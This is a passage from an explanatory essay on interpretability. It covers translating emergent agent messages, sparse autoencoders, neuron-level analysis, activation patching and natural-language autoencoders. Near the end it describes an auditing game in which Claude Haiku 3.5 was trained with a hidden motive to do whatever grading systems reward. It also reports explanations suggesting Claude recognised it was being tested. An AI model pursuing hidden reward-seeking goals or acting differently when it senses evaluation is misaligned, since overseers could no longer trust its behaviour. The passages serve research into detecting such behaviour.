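4. Otherwise go on to the next program, and come back later to give the earlier ones more time.

If the problem is to find two factors of a large number, for example, the user can check an answer by multiplying. With more elaborate checks that involve questioning the server, the method works for every problem in PSPACE, the very broad class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Juba and Sudan proved that the method can't go beyond that class, because the user could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

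They later extended the theory to other goals with Oded Goldreich in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2012). The user now needs a way of sensing progress that doesn't keep indicating success when the user is failing, but does indicate success when the user has found a protocol that works. Someone trying to operate an unfamiliar printer can look at the paper that comes out, which meets both conditions. If the printer is in another building, the user has no such check and could go on using a useless protocol forever.

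The search can be extremely slow. Suppose that a server ignores everything until it receives a particular password of k binary digits. The user can do no better than try the 2ᵏ possibilities, so at a thousand tries a second the worst case is:

| Length of password | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 digits | About 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
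| 60 digits | About 1.2 million trillion | 37 million years |

Juba and Sudan used servers like this to show that no universal method can avoid the exponential slowdown. Most real partners are less obstructive. If each failure ruled out half of the remaining protocols, the user would need only about 40 tries instead of a trillion. In 2011 Juba and Santosh Vempala showed that for certain simple goals, finding an efficient method is equivalent to a standard problem in machine learning, in which a program learns from its mistakes.

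The theory avoids Quine's problem by defining success as achieving a goal. If two protocols always achieve it, the user has no reason to care which is the correct translation. This seems right for printers and factoring, but it is less satisfactory when the aim is to find out what the other party thinks. The user would then need a way to sense progress towards that aim, and nobody has one for whales. Nobody could ethically play whales a trillion test calls either, and they may not be helpful in Juba and Sudan's sense.

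### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

Artificial agents are easier subjects because researchers can record everything they do. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein tried to translate messages that neural networks had developed while learning to cooperate. In one game, two drivers had to cross a junction without colliding, although neither could see the other. The networks' messages were lists of numbers, and there was no parallel data matching them with English.

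The researchers did have records of networks and people playing the same games. From these they could calculate what a sensible listener would believe after each message, and they matched messages that produced similar beliefs. To compare two sets of beliefs, they used a standard measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(s) log₂( p(s) / q(s) )

Here p(s) is the probability that a listener gives to situation s after the network's message, and q(s) is the probability after an English phrase. Suppose the network's message leaves the listener 90% sure that the other car is coming from the left, and otherwise it must be coming from the right. Three English phrases might then compare like this:

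| English phrase | Probability that the car is on the left | Difference from the network's message |
|---|---|---|
| "From the left" | 95% | 0.03 bits |
| "I'm going" | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| "From the right" | 5% | 3.43 bits |

The translator chooses "From the left". A simpler method would choose what people most often say in the same situations. That could well be "I'm going", because drivers say it wherever they are. Andreas and colleagues found that matching beliefs generally worked better than this simpler method when networks and human speakers played together.

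The method uses shared surroundings in place of a dictionary, so both groups must face the same situations, and there must be a record of which situation went with each message. Levy and colleagues later translated agents' messages about photographs without such a record, though their captions still came from the same collection of pictures.

Other researchers soon found reasons to be careful about such translations. In *How Agents See Things* (2018), Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni showed that agents trained to talk about photographs could play the same game successfully with images of random noise. The agents had apparently learned to describe low-level visual details, so an English translation such as "dog" could be badly misleading even if it usually picked out the right picture.

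Ryan Lowe and colleagues reported a different problem in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). They found agents that sent messages reliably reflecting what they were about to do, but their partners ignored the messages. A sensible listener could have learned something from these messages, and matching beliefs would have given them a translation. Lowe and colleagues recommended changing a message and checking whether the listener then acts differently, which is essentially a playback experiment.

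## Why does the problem return inside a neural network?

Researchers can experiment on a neural network far more freely than on a whale, and they can read every weight in it. But the weights come without any description of what they are for.

Chris Olah compares the task to working out what a finished computer program does without the code its programmers wrote. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. As Olah explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), a statement such as

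y = x + 5

is meaningless to somebody who doesn't know what x and y are. It could add five minutes to a timer or five coins to a player's purse. But x and y get their meaning from the way other statements use them, and the reader has to interpret those statements too. In a network, the weights correspond to the statements and the activations to x and y.

A compiled program has no variables labeled x or y, only a long row of bytes in memory. The reader must decide which bytes form one variable before asking what that variable stands for. Whoever found the sensor file had the same problem. A language model's activation may have several thousand numbers, and a variable could be one of them, a group of them or some mixture of them all.

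Researchers usually understand the text that goes into the network and the word that comes out, so they can work inwards from both. In a few simple designs, Olah notes, they can describe every operation in terms of the inputs and outputs without naming anything in between, but they can't do this for most networks.

Knowing a network's inputs and outputs still leaves more than one way to describe the steps between them. Suppose a program takes a number n, computes x = 2n, and then computes y = x + 5. If n is 3, x is 6 and y is 11. A reader could instead describe the middle step as u = −2n and the last as y = 5 − u, which also gives 11. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) shows more generally that if researchers know a hidden variable only through its effects, they can determine it only up to a relabelling of its values. Under some further conditions, the possible descriptions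 differ only in scale and starting point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, which is mostly harmless.

### Dividing an activation into parts

The neuron is the obvious candidate for a variable. A typical neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative.

The rule gives researchers a reason to treat neurons as units. Suppose two neurons have totals a and b, and the next layer computes 3a + b. A researcher could also describe the pair by the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, because 3a + b = 2s + d. If the network only multiplied and added, there would be no reason to prefer either description. But if a = 2 and b = −1, the rule changes b to zero, and the output is 6. If the rule acted on s = 1 and d = 3 instead, it would change neither, and the output would be 5. The rule therefore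 singles out a and b, and Olah calls such a set of axes a privileged basis.

Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons represents each feature as a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons, and that these directions overlap.

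If that is right, somebody has to find the directions, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that rebuilds each activation x from a long list of directions d₁ to dₖ, each of length 1:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

The strengths f₁ to fₖ can't be negative. Training adjusts the directions, and the way the autoencoder computes the strengths from x, to make this as small as possible on average:

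‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation x̂ is from the real one. The second penalizes the use of directions, which pushes most of the strengths toward zero. The researcher chooses the weight of this penalty, λ.

If an activation has the value 3 on one neuron and 4 on another, using the two neurons as directions reconstructs it exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. A single direction made of 0.6 of the first neuron and 0.8 of the second also reconstructs it exactly, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If many activations lie along that direction, training will probably find it.

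This objective has no term for meaning. It assumes that the network's own variables are directions and that only a few are active at once, and the results can mislead if that assumption is slightly wrong. Suppose the network has two separate variables at right angles that are always both 0 or both 1. Recording them separately adds a penalty of 2λ, but using a single direction halfway between them adds about 1.4λ. The autoencoder will merge them, for much the same reason that Quine's linguist couldn't separate rabbits from their attached parts.

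The choice of λ and k also affects which directions the autoencoder finds. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, considers the view that a network has one true list of features. If it did, larger and better-tuned autoencoders should converge on that list. In the comments on the essay, its author reports knowing of no evidence that they do, even in toy models.

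### How the units get their labels

Dividing the activations gives researchers thousands of unlabeled units. To label one, they usually run the network on a lot of text, collect the passages where the unit is most active, and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. They can then ask a judge who hasn't seen the passages to use the label to predict where else the unit will be active.

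These labels can predict a lot. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents study the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and describe each one. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than it sounds, because a label that is too broad can still do well. Random text seldom mentions ships, so the label "ships" would work for a neuron that responds only to the *Titanic*. More impressively, a model used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

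The labeller can only use concepts it already has to notice what passages have in common. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have other, unrelated functions. Cammarata found that it was often active because the next word would be "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it examined only the words that came before.

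Olah had already noticed that defining a feature as a property of the input that people can describe leaves out any feature humans don't understand. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, because "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be divided, whatever those turn out to be. This definition doesn't depend on what people can describe, though they still have to label the features.

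A label also depends on which texts the labeller saw. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers wanted to interpret networks partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A label based on ordinary text may be accurate for other ordinary text but fail in those situations.

### The return to neurons

Autoencoders became popular because interpreting individual neurons seemed hopeless. In 2023, a human rater scored neurons in one of Anthropic's small models for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that both the tools and the networks have since improved, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the difficulty.

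The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, another open language model, that counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks most neurons with a puzzling mixture of jobs acquired it in small, reasonable steps. For instance, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

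Cammarata also retrained an old image network with later improvements to its design. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. This is good evidence that some of the difficulty came from poor design. It may also explain why *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found neurons to be a poor choice of unit in AlexNet, an even older network.

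Other researchers reached similar conclusions about language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations could be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, looked at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

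One of their examples shows how much depends on which end of the neuron the labeller looks at. A neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and also for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks polysemantic. But the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which its automatic label doesn't mention. (The lanterns in the church tower had the same two sides, report and instruction.)

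The labeller still has to decide whether "John" counts as one meaning, because the neuron handles one word and two very different names. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation researchers will ignore. Tigges and colleagues say much the same, and accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Even if every neuron were easy to understand, there might be too many of them to read. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed if their error was allowed to rise by the same amount. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but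 the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number matters more here because a person trying to follow one prediction has to read every neuron it needs.

Neurons seem useful in practice, but not clearly better than the alternatives. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

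The essay on the strong feature hypothesis raises a problem that applies to both neurons and directions. If a model understands a concept by activating the feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Adding another feature to interpret the first would start a regress like the one Hofstadter found in messages. In a later review of the essay, the author says this objection was probably always fatal to the idea that features have meanings by themselves, and concludes that it is "functions that give the representations meaning". Olah's remark about x and y implies the same. To find out what a unit means, researchers therefore have to find out what the rest of the network does with it.

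### Experiments on activations

Interventions are this field's experiments, and the simplest way to see what they establish is to follow one through. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using sentences of this kind:

*When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to*

The model should continue with "Anna". Its score is the amount by which it prefers "Anna" to "Tom".

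In activation patching, the researcher copies part of the network's activity from one run into another. Suppose the score is 4 for the sentence above, and 0 for the same sentence with two different names in place of Anna and Tom. The researcher runs the second sentence, but replaces the output of one component with its output from the first. If the score for "Anna" rises to 3, that component has recovered

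(3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75

of the difference. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. In Munigety's experiment, a single head recovered 1.02, slightly more than the whole difference.

So the model uses what this head produces. The experiment doesn't show what the head's output means, because "Anna", "the first name in the sentence" and "the name that occurs once" all fit the result. Changing the order to "When Tom and Anna went to the park" would test the second meaning, and Munigety's sentences came in both orders. To separate the other two, a researcher could copy the head's output into a sentence where Anna occurs twice and Tom once. If the output means "Anna", it should push the model towards "Anna" even there.

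Munigety also trained a sparse autoencoder and found features that were much more active for one name than for the others. Removing one of these features lowered the score by 0.7, from an average of 3.73, and the model was still right on 98% of the sentences after fifteen were removed at once. The most selective features also tended to have the least effect. As with probes, the network may hardly use what the autoencoder finds, even though someone labelling the features by their strongest examples would naturally take them for the model's record of who is who.

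A small effect can also mean that something else has taken over. When researchers disable an important attention head, backup heads sometimes do more of the work, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* describes. That paper also explains why the direction of the experiment matters. Consider a network in which two parts, A and B, contribute to the right answer:

| How A and B contribute | Disable A while B works | Restore A while B stays disabled |
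|---|---|---|
| The network needs both | The answer fails | The answer still fails |
| Either is enough | The answer survives | The answer returns |

A researcher will miss A in the second row by only disabling parts, and in the first row by only restoring them.

A large effect can also mislead. Goodfire published a demonstration using a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B answers it with "Scar", the film's villain. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons connected with the film, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

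Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much a result like this proves. The first test used questions about capital cities with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm, and a group of 12 neurons in a much smaller model:

| What Yavuz did | Change in the right answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | Down 27% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | About none |
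| Gave the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions | About none |

The first two rows look just like Goodfire's evidence, and alone they would suggest that the neurons hold the model's knowledge of capitals. The third row is strong evidence against this. The neurons' values were almost the same whatever the question, so they can't have carried the information about which city to choose. The model could need these neurons to answer without storing the answer in them, just as a radio needs power to play the news but doesn't receive the news through its power cable.

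Yavuz then tried two-step questions, where the model has to get from *The Lion King* to Simba, then from Simba to Scar, and copied in the values that 12 neurons had taken on the simpler question of who the main character is. Across three models and 32 such chains, the answer then began with the intermediate step, here "Simba", 26 times. Copying values into random neurons never had this effect. This is better evidence that the neurons carry something specific, but it is not conclusive. Values from an unrelated chain also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect was disruption.

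For ordinary engineering, use may be all that matters. An engineer who wants a model to stop producing "Scar" can remove the neurons and check that it has stopped. But finding out what the model was representing requires further facts, and theories of content try to identify which facts would settle the question.

### How many explanations fit?

Each of Yavuz's groups had only 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets. In 17 of the 28 chains where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change it. A researcher who found only one of these subsets could have published a convincing account of where the answer comes from, and so could a researcher who found only the other.

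Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations of some very small networks. One had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and a single output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this in steps. Here are two of them:

| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | XOR |
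|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One method computes the second and third columns and outputs 1 if both are 1. The other computes the fourth and fifth columns and outputs 1 if either is 1. Explaining the network means identifying which method it uses and which neurons hold the intermediate results.

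The researchers followed two strategies that people use on real models:

- **Find the place first.** They tried every part of the network by itself and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for every consistent way to read the neurons in each part as logical steps, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all.
- **Find the algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose values they could exchange between runs with exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

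These counts exclude explanations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, so trivial relabellings don't account for them. As the network's two layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

The first count probably overstates the problem. A part that computes XOR after everything else is deleted isn't necessarily the part the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest requiring an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out. The second count is harder to dismiss, since it comes from interventions on the working network. The researchers also point out that simplicity can't determine which explanation is right, because many of the rivals are equally simple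 and it would be odd to reject a quite different explanation for using one extra neuron.

Nobody can list all the explanations of a large language model, so nobody knows how these numbers would grow. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They also ask whether having many explanations is always a problem. If two explanations let an engineer predict and control the model's behaviour equally well, the engineer can use either. This resembles Juba and Sudan's answer to Quine and has the same limit, since two explanations that have given the same predictions on every test so far may give different ones for an untested case.

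### Can any algorithm be fitted to any network?

Méloux and colleagues tied each logical step to particular neurons. Researchers who work with directions have more freedom, because they first pass the activation through an alignment map, a reversible transformation meant to gather each of the algorithm's variables in one place. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if there is no limit on the map's complexity.

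They proved that any algorithm for a task will then fit any network that performs the task perfectly, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to carry out the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The reason is roughly that each sentence produces a different activation. A complicated enough map can identify the sentence from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and output a new activation that makes the network give that answer. The algorithm is then in the map and needn't be in the network. Putnam's argument about reference relied on a similar freedom to choose the map.

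The researchers showed that this can happen in practice, using sentences about two people, like Munigety's. In one, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the correct next word is "Juana". Their algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Changing this variable from "second" to "first" makes the algorithm answer "Kristi". The researchers tested whether changing the corresponding part of the activation makes the network answer "Kristi" too.

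They tried this on four sizes of Pythia language model. Only the two larger sizes ever learn the task. But with a complicated map, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of all four sizes, which have random weights and can't do the task at all. In a separate experiment on a small untrained network, the fit was over 80%.

A good fit is more informative when the maps are simpler. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the activation but not bend it, the fit in the largest model rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. We would expect this if the map were finding something the model had learned. But they couldn't justify the restriction on principle. Other work has found information that networks encode nonlinearly, which linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, depending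 on whether there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly.

Comparing explanations seems to require some restriction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that one circuit can have several correct interpretations at different levels of detail, and that researchers must limit which alignments they permit. These limits often go unstated. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind this research, notes that researchers who use activation patching assume that they have found all the routes by which information reaches the output, and that the patch doesn't activate a route the network doesn't normally use.

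A second restriction is to test the map on new material, as Blegen did with Linear B. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it fit poorly. The map had apparently learned the particular names rather than who gave what to whom. This test doesn't require deciding beforehand how the network encodes information, but someone still has to choose which changes in the material the map should handle.

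Researchers can also check whether their method finds an explanation where there shouldn't be one. Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard methods of the time found activity related to social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), named after that study, says that probes, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, and recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. On the Pythia models, complicated maps fail this kind of test because they fit the untrained versions as well as the trained ones, while linear maps do much better on a model that has learned the task than on one that hasn't.

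## Can a model be trained to put activations into words?

Methods based on neurons, directions and alignment maps still require someone to put into words what a unit stands for. Researchers have recently trained language models to do this. The model receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes about it in English.

Researchers have the text that produced each activation, but nobody can supply a correct English translation of the activation itself, so there is no parallel data to train a model on. They have tried two ways around this. One is to train the model only on questions whose answers they already know. The other is to require that a second model can reconstruct the activation from the English, much as the systems that translated without a dictionary had to recover the original sentence.

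### Questions with known answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used questions with known answers. An activation oracle is a language model that receives one or more activations along with a question in English. Its training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

| Where the activations come from | A typical question | How the researchers know the answer |
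|---|---|---|
| A chat in which the model has hidden instructions, such as to act like a pirate | What is the assistant's tone? | They have the instructions |
| A film review | Is this sentiment positive? | Somebody had already labelled the review |
| A passage of ordinary text | What words come next? | They have the passage |

A researcher could answer all of these questions by reading the text. The oracle is only useful if it can also answer questions that the text doesn't settle, so the method relies on training with tone and sentiment generalizing to things that nobody could label. Unlike a probe, an oracle can attempt questions it wasn't trained on, but the researcher then has to decide whether its answer is based on the activations or is just a guess.

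Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that had learned to play the party game Taboo. Each model gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before the Taboo training. Asked for the secret word, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the network. That is good evidence of generalization. But on one of the three kinds of secret in the study, the researchers did better without looking inside the network, by getting the model to complete a sentence such as "The secret is".

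The oracle's wrong answers look much like its right ones. Its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without known answers. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses two language models adapted from the one under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short English text, called an explanation. The reconstructor receives only that text and has to produce the original activation. Training repeats four steps:

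1. Run some ordinary text through the model under study and record its activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Have the verbalizer write an explanation, V(h).
3. Have the reconstructor turn the explanation into an activation, R(V(h)), and measure how far this is from h.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with small errors become more likely.

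The aim is to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

To report the result, the researchers compare it with a system that ignores the explanation and always guesses the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstructor) / (error of always guessing the average)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. (Sparse autoencoders also learn by rebuilding activations, but from directions instead of English.)

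The formula doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even to be in English. If the verbalizer wrote "lamp lamp zebra" for every activation about Korean history, and the reconstructor learned to turn this back into the right kind of activation, the error would be just as small as if the text had mentioned Korea. Some early training runs produced garbled text while the variance explained went up.

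To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both models a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. For a passage that stopped at "Annals of the Jos", the list included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. After this step alone, the fraction of variance explained was 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the round trip then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During that training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from straying too far from its initial way of writing.

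So the link to English comes from the warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the text, never an activation, so its summaries are informed guesses about what a model might be doing with the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner gave one version of the system a warm start on implausible claims. After full training, that version reached a variance explained of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version, but an AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version. Training on the round trip had barely corrected the bad start, and it had also reduced the standard version's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. Zhang and Turner used a small model, and nobody has validated the judge behind these percentages, but the similar reconstruction scores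 don't depend on the judge.

### Checking explanations against behaviour

The researchers at Anthropic used other tests besides the reconstruction score. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already contained "rabbit", which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

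To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one activation from the other, and added the difference to the model's real activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

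One weakness of this test is that the edited text contained the word the researchers hoped to see, so the intervention may simply have made "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference, odd answers became much more common. However, the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't seem to occur through the model's public interface.

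Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the added difference may instead work like a line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. This objection seems right, and Friedman and Duede made the same one about probes.

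In the most convincing case, the explanations led researchers to the cause of a fault, which they could then confirm without relying on the explanations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations referred to the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, they referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

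### False details

Explanations also contain plainly wrong claims. One explanation for the carrot couplet included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt, as Anthropic pointed out in its announcement. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were right more often than claims that appeared once. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and seek independent evidence before trusting a particular claim.

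More training didn't make false claims rarer, possibly because a false detail can still help the reconstructor. For example, the name of a Korean source narrows the topic to Korean history even if the passage never cites that source. The deletion tests fit this idea. Removing a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction most, but removing a false claim related to the text hurt it more than removing an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy. Šekrst and Geld conclude more generally that a text can identify an activation without describing it truthfully.

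Readers can check an explanation's quotations against the prompt, but the prompt doesn't show whether its claims about what the model believes are true. Anthropic reports that for 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, explanations suggested that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When researchers rewrote test prompts to seem more realistic, the signs of awareness stayed the same or became rarer. The explanations therefore probably track some real difference between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark would produce the same results.

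### Is an explanation more than a summary of the prompt?

Even an accurate explanation isn't much use if it contains only what anybody could read in the prompt. Denamganaï makes this worry precise. Let Y be a fact that the text T settles, such as what the user asked for. The model computes its activation h from the text, and the verbalizer writes its explanation z from the activation. Each step can lose information about Y but can't add any, so

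I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

where I(Y; z) is the number of bits of information that z gives about Y. For facts like these, the explanation can never contain more than the text. It can add something only about facts that also depend on the model, such as a secret word it has learned.

Many tests of these methods don't involve such facts. Millicent Li and colleagues, whose work Denamganaï summarises, found that a system with access only to the text could pass the existing tests. They also found that verbalizers' descriptions often draw on information in the verbalizer itself, which may not be in the model under study. Audrey Anurin concluded that the autoencoders released for open models mostly summarise their input, and that much of their reconstruction score comes from doing so.

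Li's group had devised a test with invented people to separate reading the activations from summarising the prompt. Researchers train a model on made-up biographies, then give it a prompt containing only a name and try to read the person's favourite food or sport from the activations. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the answers weren't in the prompt and the oracles had never trained on the biographies, so they must have got at least some of the answers from the activations.

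*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for autoencoders. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to play Taboo, gave the difference to the verbalizer, and recovered the secret word for most of the trained models. The most informative activations preceded the user's prompt, so the word can't have come from anything the user wrote.

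The researchers also tried arithmetic on activations. In a well-known example from word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". They made more than 30,000 such combinations from activations, and the explanations contained the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time when they used the activation at the word itself. The subtracted word almost never appeared. Word association can't explain most of this, because the expected word still appeared 77% to 82% of the time in cases where explanations of the third word's activation alone ("woman" in the example) never contained it. The verbalizer had trained only on ordinary activations, so it must respond to their structure fairly systematically.

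The evidence from Anthropic's auditing game is harder to interpret. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which was to do whatever it believed the systems that grade AI answers would reward, including putting chocolate in recipes. Without seeing the training data, AI investigators found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the documents that had taught the motive. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. The clue may be equally useful to an investigator either way, but its source matters for deciding whether the verbalizer can put activations into words.

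Denamganaï's inequality limits how much information an explanation contains, but not how easily a particular reader can use it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to work out the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of the writer of an English essay. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with explanations of its own activations than with the document itself. The explanations can't have contained more information about the writer than the document did. They seem to have put into words something that the model had inferred but couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better with the document alone than Qwen3-8B did with either the document or the explanations.

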